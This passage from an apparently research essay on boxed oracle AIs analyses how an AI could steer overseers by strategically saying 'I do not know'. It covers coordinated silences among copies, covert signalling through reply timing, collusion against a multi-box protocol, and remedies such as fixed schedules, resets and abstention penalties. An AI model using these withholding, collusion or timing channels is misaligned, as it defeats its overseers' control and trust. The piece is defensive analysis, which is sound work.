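AIs can coordinate their silences like this only if they reason in something like the functional way, or at least keep to bargains they would have made when they knew less. They must also be able to predict one another, which is easy for copies and harder for AIs with different designs. Finally, they must arrive at the same plan, and it must leave them better off by their own standards.

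Philosophers have not settled whether the reasoning is sound. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by a self-described academic decision theorist, is by his own description pretty negative about the theory. Dai's puzzle divides even people sympathetic to the theory. Some commenters on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* held that an AI should act on the policy it would have chosen before it knew whether it had won. Others replied that an AI that knows it has won gains nothing from the loser, who has no leverage left. One commenter switched sides more than once and then admitted being confused.

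Bargaining over a digit of pi may also seem odd, since the digit was never a matter of chance. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* compares the digit to a safe whose combination you can find only by solving a logic problem. Not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not knowing the solution.

The dispute over how an AI should reason offers the overseers little reassurance, because what matters to them is how their AI actually reasons. Building an AI that reasons causally would not be enough either. If such an AI cannot tell which of many identical copies it is, it may still pick the policy that would be best for all of them.

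The objection can also hold without decision theory, which comes in only because Christiano gives every question to a new AI. A single AI that answers a whole series of questions and cares about where they lead can plan by itself when to say "I do not know". Copies of one program may also share a habit, such as keeping quiet about a certain kind of design, because they had the same training. They will then answer "I do not know" to the same questions without having reasoned about one another.

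### Fixed plans and test questions

The 2022 proposal for the IP-Oracle suggests that overseers decide in advance which question will follow each possible reply, so that the AI cannot lure them into asking something they had never considered. This is not enough by itself, because Christiano's search is already such a plan, and one silence redirected it from 010 to 101. A branching plan of 20 yes-or-no questions can also have more than a million endings, too many for the overseers to inspect one by one.

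A stricter plan asks the same questions in the same order whatever the replies, and treats a missing answer as if nobody had asked the question. For example, if the AI does not prove that a new bridge design is sound, the engineers keep the old design and do not go on to the next candidate. By not answering, the AI can only preserve the status quo, though that might be what it wants. This severely limits the overseers, because they cannot run any search that uses one reply to choose the next question. Even according to the 2022 proposal, overseers might not be able to devise a plan in advance that achieves anything ambitious.

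Another remedy is to mix in questions whose answers the overseers already know. They can make such a question by choosing an answer first, such as the setting 101, and then writing conditions that it satisfies. If an AI withholds a tenth of its answers at random, the chance that it answers all 30 easy test questions and so escapes detection is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

But an AI that wants to steer would choose when to withhold an answer, and in the three-bit search it needed to do so only once. Test questions catch this only if the AI cannot tell them from the questions on which it would want to be silent, and an AI far better at mathematics than its overseers may be able to tell a puzzle built around a hidden solution from a real one. Failing a test also does not prove that the AI withheld an answer, because the overseers know that an answer exists but not whether the AI could find it. To tell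 withholding from inability, they would have to be good at judging difficulty. For the same reason, it is hard to reward only the honest abstentions.

### Several AIs on the same question

When the overseers put the same question to several AIs, one valid proof is enough to answer it, however many of the others reply "I do not know". Withholding a proof therefore has no effect if another AI supplies one. If each of ten AIs independently had a 50% chance of withholding its proof, the chance that all ten would do so would be 1 in 1,024. The channel should report only whether at least one proof arrived, because a list of which AIs had answered would let them send up to ten bits.

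All of this depends on the AIs being independent. Ten copies of the same AI may be no better than one. The overseers need AIs that differ enough not to share plans or habits, and they have to pay for and guard every one.

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* relies more heavily on such differences. Its boxed AIs submit proofs in ordinary language that they are aligned, and judge one another's proofs. No program can check such proofs, so the protocol finds the largest group of AIs whose verdicts usually agree and treats the majority view in that group as the truth. The paper compares the idea to a professor who separates students who all blamed a flat tyre for missing an exam, and asks each which tyre it was.

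A theorem about the protocol assumes that honest AIs make independent mistakes, and that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on each item with probability exactly one half. If honest AIs are wrong 10% of the time, two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the items. This is far enough above one half that, by the theorem, the protocol can identify the honest members of a group of ten AIs with about 99% probability after 200 items.

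The protocol depends almost entirely on the assumption about dishonest pairs, which is hard to believe. Two AIs that approve every proof will always agree, even without communicating. If six of the ten did this, they would form the largest group, and the protocol would treat their verdicts as true. The students with the flat tyre could also do better than chance by all naming the tyre that seemed most obvious.

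The paper tries to prevent collusion by denying the AIs enough memory to simulate one another and by terminating any AI caught hiding messages. But it also uses functional decision theory to argue that the overseers should not terminate the remaining AIs after the first release, since AIs that foresaw this would be tempted to cheat from the start. It is awkward to assume that the AIs can predict their overseers this well but cannot predict each other at all. The paper acknowledges that running many boxed superintelligences requires a lot of computation and raises the overall risk that one escapes. It leaves open how to make them different enough.

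Checkable answers let the overseers avoid the worst of this. They need only one AI that is willing to answer when the others say "I do not know", whereas the Multi-Box Protocol needs honest AIs to form the largest group that agrees.

### Resetting the AI

Overseers can also restore the AI to the same saved state before each question, as they do in rewindable proofs. The AI then has no memory of earlier questions, so it cannot keep track of a plan or build on its earlier answers.

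The AI may not need to remember earlier questions, because it can work out their answers from the current question. If it is asked "Is there a solution that begins with 1001?" and knows how the search works, it can infer that the overseers got a "no" for 0, a "yes" for 10, a "yes" for 100 and a "no" for 1000. The AI that withheld 010 needed no memory. If the AI starts from the same state every time, it can also predict its own behaviour on the other questions perfectly, which is the ideal condition for the kind of cooperation Yudkowsky described.

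Resetting is still worth doing if it is easy, because it stops the simplest form of long-term planning. It also prevents the AI from using what it learned on one problem to solve the next.

### An AI with no stake in the answer

Bengio and colleagues try to remove the motive for steering. They write that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed, whereas they want to train the AI in a way that makes it unlikely to develop preferences. The core of their Scientist AI is a "disinterested" predictor that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data.

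The predictor's training is "consequence-invariant", meaning it rewards the predictor for explaining the data and never for what happens after people act on a prediction. The training data also distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor treats people's goals and lies as things to explain and does not learn to imitate them. The predictor is also stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one query to the next.

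The design also leaves the decision to abstain to a program separate from the AI, which people can read and audit. The program compares the predicted risk of harm from answering with the risk from abstaining, and releases a "no prediction" symbol if the difference is too large. The overseers can therefore find out which rule led to an abstention. But the risk estimates still come from the predictor, which could suppress an answer by exaggerating the harm it would do.

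Bengio and colleagues do not claim that training can never produce a dangerous predictor. They bound the probability that it does:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Training passes through predictors that fit the data to varying degrees. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. As an illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such errors.

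This argument covers harms that need many errors or very large ones, but a single missing answer was enough to turn 010 into 101. The best reply is that a predictor with no aims might fail to answer but would have no reason to do so where silence favours 101, so its silences would be noise. That reply works only if the predictor has no aims. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden optimiser inside the network remains a concern, but argue that it would have to leave traces in the predictor's explanations or errors.

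The remedy rules out training that rewards an AI for the results of its answers, and the step that sorts claims from facts exists so far only as a list of requirements. Like Christiano's scheme, the remedy depends on an assumption about the AI's motives, although a proof checker would still keep out false answers if that assumption were wrong. The guarantee covers one predictor at a time, and Bengio and colleagues leave the case of several interacting predictors to future work. It therefore does not yet extend to a search like Christiano's, in which one AI's silence determines what the next AI is asked.

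## What a time limit settles and what it costs

A boxed AI that can only answer or stay silent can send at most one bit per question, provided it cannot also choose when to reply. A time limit removes that choice and ends searches that might otherwise go on for ever. Preventing the AI from signalling through timing only makes the overseers wait, but cutting off a search leaves them unsure what a missing answer means.

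### Replies at a fixed moment

If the channel reports "proved" as soon as the proof checker accepts a proof, an AI that finds one at once can submit it in any of an hour's 3,600 seconds. Its choice of second can carry

log₂ 3,600 ≈ 11.8 bits

If the overseers' clock records milliseconds, the figure rises to almost 22 bits. Even if it records only whole seconds, the timing of the answers would carry about 945 bits over 80 questions that the AI can answer, enough for a message of more than a hundred letters.

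Reporting at a fixed time removes all of this, whether the report comes after ten minutes, as in Christiano's scheme, or after an hour, as with the gatekeeper. But longer rounds make the overseers wait longer for an answer that takes many rounds. Christiano's faster search takes about half a day at ten minutes a round and would take more than three days at an hour a round. The gatekeeper releases a whole answer in one round, so it can give the AI six times as long.

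The filter in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* accepts messages until the moment it reports, which leaves no time to check a proof that arrives in the last second. In practice the overseers need to set the submission deadline far enough before the report to check the longest proof they allow. If the checker is still running when the report is due, the proof has to count as missing. Otherwise the AI could delay the report by sending a proof that is slow to check, and so could again send a signal through the report's timing.

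This means the overseers wait the full hour even when the AI needs only a second. They also never learn how long the AI took, which would have helped them set the next limit, although an untrusted AI could have faked that time.

### Searches that may never end

A simple program can look for a proof by listing every string of symbols, shortest first, and running the proof checker on each. The program will eventually reach a proof if one exists. Otherwise it will run forever, and someone watching it will never know whether the next string is the proof.

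No program can work out in advance, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. This follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Suppose a program D could always answer that question correctly. Somebody could then write a program G that reads another program's code, uses D to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code, and does the opposite. G runs for ever if D predicts stopping, and stops if D predicts running for ever. When G reads its own code, D's prediction about G is wrong either way, so D cannot exist. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares the problem to watching a kettle, because waiting can confirm that it boils but never that it won't.

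Computer scientists call a type of question undecidable if no single program answers every case correctly. Logicians also use the word for a single statement that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, and a boxed AI can never submit a valid proof or disproof of such a statement. The overseers may ask about one without knowing it. For example, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, but Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that the usual axioms of mathematics might not determine which.

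A length limit gets rid of undecidability. "Is there a proof of at most L symbols?" always has an answer that a program can find, because there are only finitely many strings to check. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are

2ᴸ⁺¹ − 2

of them. For L = 100 that is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would need some 80,000 years. A proof of 100 bits is also tiny, about as long as a dozen letters of text.

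Better methods skip most of the strings, and experts have recently had to reconsider how fast the best ones can be. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI announced on 26 October a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any program can solve certain problems (in its standard form, logic puzzles like the one with three switches). If the disproof is right, faster methods exist than most experts expected, but they could still be far too slow to use. A method that took 2 to the power √n steps for a puzzle with n variables would be a huge improvement on 2ⁿ, but it would still take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for a puzzle with a million variables.

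### What a computation budget makes possible

Pérez-Acle's paper is about a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. One of its rules is that a program must never open a certain safe, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If a program does open the safe, running it until it does so provides the evidence. But no method can supply evidence for every program that never opens the safe. A program might simulate a second program and open the safe if and only if the second one stops. Evidence that the first program never opens the safe would then be evidence that the second runs for ever, so a method that always found such evidence would solve the halting problem.

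Two other rules are harder to check: that a program's output must never depend on a secret, and that every request must eventually get an answer. Some violations of each rule have no checkable evidence either.

One of his examples is a program that tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but nobody has proved this. Pérez-Acle ran tests of up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and the program passed them all. A similar program, built on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001. Passing a long test shows that a program did not open the safe during the test, but nobody currently knows whether the Goldbach program would open it later.

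If the rule is changed from "never opens the safe" to "does not open the safe within T steps", a gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program for T steps. The paper's budget theorem proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can do much better. For any such gatekeeper, somebody can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts: it opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". A verdict that comes well before step T is therefore wrong. On a standard model of a computer, a gatekeeper that is always right must spend at least about

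T / c

steps on this program, where c is a constant that depends on the gatekeeper.

The program itself is short because it stores the budget as a single number, T. Doubling the budget makes the question about one bit longer but doubles the work. A budget of 2⁶⁰ steps can be written in a few dozen bits, and using it up would take more than 36 years at a billion steps per second.

Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the whole budget was always right, and the seven faster ones were always wrong. Random programs were much easier to judge. About 1.6% of 2.2 million were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught them all. An eight-step test caught every unsafe program of four instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. A limit that works well for short questions can therefore be too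 low for longer ones, even when nobody is trying to defeat it.

This is fairly good news if the overseers write the questions, because the AI cannot pick the hard cases. It is bad news if the AI writes programs for people to run, because a hostile AI can write one that behaves well until any quick test is over. Under the theorem, the gatekeeper can still be both fast and never wrong if it abstains on some programs. The theorem assumes that the gatekeeper works alone. With a doubly efficient interactive proof, the AI could run the program and spare the overseers much of the work, provided the computation has few layers.

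### What a timeout is evidence for

When the time limit expires without a valid proof, the overseers know only that they did not receive one in time, not that none exists. Even an honest AI may have needed more time, or it may have found an argument but failed to formalize it.

A timeout can still be evidence. Let p be the probability, before the round, that an acceptable proof exists, and q the chance that the AI would deliver it within the budget if it did. After a timeout, the probability that a proof exists is

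p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If p is 50% and the AI delivers 90% of the proofs that exist, a timeout lowers the probability that a proof exists to about 9%. If the AI delivers only 3% of them, the probability falls only to about 49%. Overseers seldom know this share, q, for a new kind of question, and they know it least for an AI that may be holding proofs back.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

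FrontierMath Erdős shows that a timeout can mean very little. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published this set of 68 open conjectures on 1 September 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Paul Erdős's mathematical problems, chose them because they are difficult and interesting. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without internet access, and a proof checker verifies the result. The AI gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 of computing or 72 hours of working time, whichever runs out first.

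Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra's other 66 attempts all ran out of money before reaching the 72-hour limit.

One of those 66 attempts did disprove problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it had cost $405, which was $105 over the limit. The problem dates from 1931 and asks how small the largest number in a set can be if every selection from the set has a different total. The attempt ran past the limit because the testers had calculated Astra's spending at an older model's prices, which were about half its own. For the same reason, the failed attempts continued until they had really cost between $545 and $572.

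They also made attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures, including the two from the official run. The published costs are enough to calculate how many attempts would have succeeded under various limits.

| Limit per attempt | Problem 1 (4 attempts) | Problem 74 (6) | Problem 126 (4) | Problem 548 (3) | Problem 571 (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
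| $100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $200 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $400 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| $800 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| $1,600 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The lower rows may understate what such limits would achieve, because some of the failed attempts may have had smaller budgets. An AI that knows its limit may also work differently when the limit is lower. Even so, the same model on the same problem could give "I do not know" at $200 and a solution at $400, and its solutions to problem 74 ranged in cost from $47 to $271.

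Others have since solved more of the problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Astra solved two of those in the official run, so 15 of the 66 conjectures that it failed to settle within the budget had a solution two months later. Concluding from the timeouts that no proof or disproof existed would already have been wrong for almost a quarter of the 66.

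### How long to allow

The limit has to leave enough time for checking. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI result with an 18-page written proof whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a theorem that nobody had yet formalised. The largest example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Anthropic's Claude had found it, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

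Suppose a checker gets through 1,000 lines per second. It would need 20 minutes for the 1.2 million lines and almost five hours for the 17 million. Both proofs would have failed under a ten-minute limit, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also have failed under a one-hour limit, even if the AI had found it instantly. The overseers should also cap the number of steps the checker may take, because a single line of Lean can require a very long calculation.

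A time limit does not determine how much searching the AI may do. In a test that First Proof (2026) ran in October, each system had 24 hours for ten research problems. GPT-6 Astra by itself answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around the same model, answered nine for $1,888, more than 50 times as much. "Not found in 24 hours" is therefore hard to interpret unless the overseers also record how much computing the AI used. They can set a separate computing budget and still send the report at a fixed time.

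Past results are an uncertain guide to how long a time limit should be. The average result in OpenAI's October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company did not publish the computing time for individual problems. Without those times, nobody can tell how many of the results a three-hour limit would have cut off.

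Overseers who do not know how hard a question is can start with a small budget and double it after every failure. Suppose a proof costs $10,000 to find and they begin at $100. They spend $12,700 on seven failed rounds and then $10,000 on the round that succeeds, for a total of $22,700. If they had raised the budget by $100 each time, they would have spent $505,000. With doubling, the total stays below three times the proof's cost, as long as that cost is the same in every round and at least as high as the first budget.

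The operators could keep the work from failed rounds by letting the AI continue where it left off. But the AI would then remember the earlier rounds, which would make it easier to plan when to withhold an answer.

The cost varies between rounds, though, as Astra's attempts on problem 74 show. When a round fails through bad luck, it may be better to repeat it with the same budget and new random numbers. Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts, for $363. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 70% of the time, but three attempts are very little evidence for the one-in-three estimate.

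Overseers can't learn from either method when to give up. Epoch AI made 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures that Astra never solved, and all of them failed. All attempts, successful or not, cost more than $220,000 in total, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution at the official limit. They would like to see a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts. Overseers would need that information to set a sensible limit.

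### What an extension reveals

Raising the time budget in stages gives the AI back some control over timing. Suppose there are eleven rounds, the first lasting one minute and each later one twice as long as the one before, and the overseers see a report after each. An AI that finds a proof at once can submit it in any of the eleven rounds or never. These twelve possible outcomes can carry about 3.6 bits, which is much less than the 11.8 bits an AI could send by choosing which second of an hour to reply in, but more than the one bit it could send in a single round. The overseers can get back to one bit by always waiting for the whole schedule to finish and reading one report at the end, but then every question takes 34 hours.

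Resetting the AI after each round does not solve this, because it can tell which round it is in from its budget. Hiding the budget might make the AI less effective. In Epoch AI's official run, because of the pricing mistake, a tool showed Astra about $140 left when it had already spent its $300. Astra paced its work by that figure, and Adamczewski and Bloom accept that it might have behaved differently if it had known the true figure.

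Deciding on extensions as they come up is riskier still. An AI that gets another two hours learns that the overseers have no answer yet and want one enough to spend more computing time on it. If the AI wants that time for its own purposes, it can get more by withholding a proof it already has. The overseers can avoid rewarding silence by fixing the schedule before the first round and giving more time to the questions that matter most to them. They should also not let the AI ask for more time, because no proof checker can confirm its claim to be close to a proof.

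## How to reward an accurate "I do not know"

An AI can say "I do not know" to withhold an answer, but language models more often claim to know things they don't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

### Why a guess beats a blank

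Kalai and colleagues blame grading for much of the guessing by language models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I do not know". A guess with probability p of being correct therefore earns p points on average, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining.

In one review of ten widely used tests, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a graded scale, but its instructions suggest that "I do not know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

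Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 8 of the 40 right and scores 68. A developer who chooses by accuracy will pick the second model, even though it gave 32 false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report a similar result for real models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

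Better models will not solve the problem, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, but that a model can still avoid false answers by abstaining.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to take points off for wrong answers. The overseers choose a threshold t, the confidence above which they want an answer. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). An AI whose answer has a probability p of being correct can then expect

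p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so answering pays only above the threshold.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, and the 2026 paper gives 3.) An AI that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. If it is 90% sure, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. In the example with two models and 100 questions, the model that abstains still scores 60, but the one that guesses now scores 68 − 3 × 32 = −28.

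The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. If a false answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the penalty should be 9, which corresponds to t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues want test writers to state the threshold in the question. Otherwise models can't adapt to the penalty, and whether a cautious or a bold model scores best will depend on which penalty was chosen.

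The rule needs a grader who knows the correct answer. Developers have the answers when they train or test a model on old exam questions, but the overseers of a boxed AI mostly ask questions they cannot answer themselves.

### When every answer needs a proof

A proof checker makes the penalty unnecessary. The one-round protocol treats an invalid proof as if the AI had sent nothing, so the AI gets the same reward for guessing as for staying silent.

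Overseers still have to get the AI to look for a proof. Let q be the probability that a search finds one and c what the search costs the AI. If a proof earns R and an abstention earns A, an AI that searches can expect qR + (1 − q)A − c, and an AI that gives up at once gets A. Searching is therefore worthwhile when

q × (R − A) > c

Suppose the AI gets 10 points for a proof, loses 1 point by searching for one, and has a 20% chance of finding it. If silence earns nothing, searching adds 2 points on average before subtracting the point lost, so the AI will search. If the overseers give 6 points for an "I do not know", searching adds only 0.8, which is less than the point lost, so the AI will not search. If they instead deduct 10 points for an "I do not know", searching adds 4.

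Overseers could make this mistake by borrowing an exam rule. Kalai and colleagues (2026) use a second version of the threshold rule, in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and an error earns 0. The two versions are equivalent for the choice between guessing and abstaining. But with t = 0.75, a correct answer earns only 0.25 more than an abstention in the second version, compared with 1 more in the first. If a search takes the same effort in both, its chance of success has to be four times as high in the second version to make it worthwhile.

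An AI may have reasons to avoid the effort of working out an answer. It may have another use for the computing time, or its developers may have trained it to keep its reasoning short. A fixed reporting time removes one other reason to stop, because the AI cannot end the round early.

Penalizing "I do not know" encourages effort, but it also penalizes AIs that could not have answered. If the question is impossible, q is 0 and the AI receives the penalty whatever it does. Overseers would like to penalize only the AIs that did not try, but they see the same "I do not know" from both kinds.

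### Punishing silence or ignoring it

Christiano's rule in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* punishes every AI that does not supply a valid proof, however hard it tried. A more recent proposal lets an AI that cannot support a claim stay silent without gaining or losing points. The AI can support a claim with a "witness" or a "wager". A witness is evidence that a verifier can check piece by piece, such as a derivation or a program with tests. A wager is a probability together with the evidence for it. The AI may offer a wager only if it cannot reasonably produce a witness. Without this restriction, it could give a cautious estimate even when a proof would be easy to produce. Witnesses and wagers also earn separate kinds of points, and the AI cannot exchange one kind for the other.

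In this proposal the verifier audits only some of the claims. Honesty pays when

αP > Δ + C

where α is the chance of an audit, P the penalty for a misrepresentation, Δ what the AI gains from an answer that passes as correct, and C the cost of producing a witness. If the verifier audits one claim in ten, Δ is 1 and C is 0.5, the penalty must be more than 15. A boxed AI faces an audit every time and gains nothing from an invalid proof, so its overseers do not need this penalty.

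An AI's motivation to try depends only on the difference R − A, so a reward of 20 with no punishment for silence motivates it exactly as much as a reward of 10 with a punishment of 10. The neutral rule, which ignores silence, has an advantage if the AI can resist being questioned, because an AI that expects an impossible question loses nothing by taking part. Under Christiano's rule, which punishes silence, it has good reason to refuse.

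The size of the difference matters more. Christiano wanted the difference to exceed anything the AI could gain by withholding a proof, because he assumed the AI was hostile. The neutral proposal weighs its rewards against the effort of producing and checking evidence, so it is better suited to an AI that cuts corners than to one that wants to take over the world. It is only a sketch, without experiments.

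Wagers would weaken a strict box. An AI that can report any whole percentage from 0 to 100 can send 101 different messages, or about 6.7 bits, compared with one bit if it can only give a proof or stay silent. Someone would also have to judge whether the evidence justifies the percentage, which a proof checker can't do.

### What models do when they know the penalty

Tests of language models give some idea of how well an AI can follow a threshold, though the models answer without proofs. Kalai and colleagues (2026) put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, then gives its first answer if it judges that the two agree and abstains otherwise. The table shows each model's average score without and with the safeguard, first under ordinary grading and then under a rule, stated in the question, that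 an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains.

| Model | Ordinary grading: without → with | Stated penalty of 1: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it lowered all their scores under ordinary grading and raised them only when grading included the stated penalty.

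The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always answered "I do not know" would have scored higher.

A model can abstain more often without following the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

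The models might have ignored the threshold because they could not tell how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed them their own answers, stated the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Two of the larger models Moon tested did much better on this task, but still barely adjusted their abstentions when they had to judge their own answers.

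These models had 3 to 32 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the leading ones, and the four leading models in the SimpleQA study did at least move in the right direction. Even so, overseers should not take frequent abstention as evidence of good judgment. They need to check whether the AI abstains more when errors carry a larger penalty, and whether it abstains on the right questions.

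### Taking the decision away from the model

A separate program can apply the threshold if the model supplies a confidence. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its earlier answer was correct, and measured the probability it gave to "yes". This probability is not reliable on its own, so Moon adjusted it using questions with known answers. The program then released an answer only if the adjusted probability was above t.

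At a threshold of 0.5, this program released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were correct. When the models decided for themselves, with the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were correct. The program scored clearly higher because it withheld fewer correct answers. At 0.75, the difference in score was too small to tell which method was better.

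The program works less well when the new questions differ from those used for the adjustment. Moon adjusted the probabilities on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which includes questions about obscure people and things. At a threshold of 0.75, the program did worse than if it had abstained on every question. This would be a serious weakness for a boxed AI, because the overseers can only make the adjustment on questions they can already answer, and they want to use it on questions they can't.

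### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into a model's training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But a model trained with a fixed penalty learns a fixed confidence threshold for answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that if errors become more harmful, developers generally have to retrain the model or switch to another.

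Moon tried to teach one small model to follow whatever threshold the question stated, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9, but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered the most. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to questions with a threshold of 0.75, both versions answered about 93% of them, up from 5% or less. The method worked better on a different model, so these failures do not show that training cannot succeed.

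Training can also go wrong in the other direction and produce a model that always abstains. Many training methods have a model attempt the same question several times and reinforce the attempts that score best. Once the model abstains on every attempt, all of them score 0, and there is nothing to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and proposes a repair based on stated confidence. The model's reward then has two parts, one for a correct answer and one for an accurate confidence:

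reward = w × y − v × (s − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the stated confidence, and w and v are weights.

The paper argues that w must be larger than v. For example, if w = 0.5 and v = 1, a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being correct gets an expected score of 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06 by giving that answer and honestly stating 30%. It does better by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0%, which scores exactly 0. With w = 1.5, the honest answer has an expected score of 0.24, which is better than the absurd answer's 0.

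A boxed AI could use the same trick if its overseers asked it to forecast whether it would find a proof. It could forecast 0% and make that come true by not trying. The overseers would have to reward a proof more than an accurate forecast, and even that works only if the AI wants the reward more than whatever it could achieve by staying silent.

### Having one model question another

Overseers can also let a second model decide which answers to keep. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) adapted the exchange between prover and verifier from interactive proofs to ordinary language models. Their method works on multiple-choice questions and needs no extra training.

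1. The prover picks an answer and supports it with three to five short claims that the verifier can check separately.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks weakest.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. In most of the tests it had up to twelve turns.
4. The system keeps the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Otherwise it abstains or passes the question on, for example to a stronger model or a person.

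Sedoc and colleagues tested the method on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In the table, coverage is the share of questions on which the system kept the answer. The last two columns apply the threshold rule with t = 0.75 to their results, first with the system giving only the answers it kept, then with it answering every question.

| Prover and verifier | Coverage | Accuracy of kept answers | Accuracy of the rest | Score, kept only | Score, all answers |
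|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| The same pair, at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 0.39 | 0.11 |
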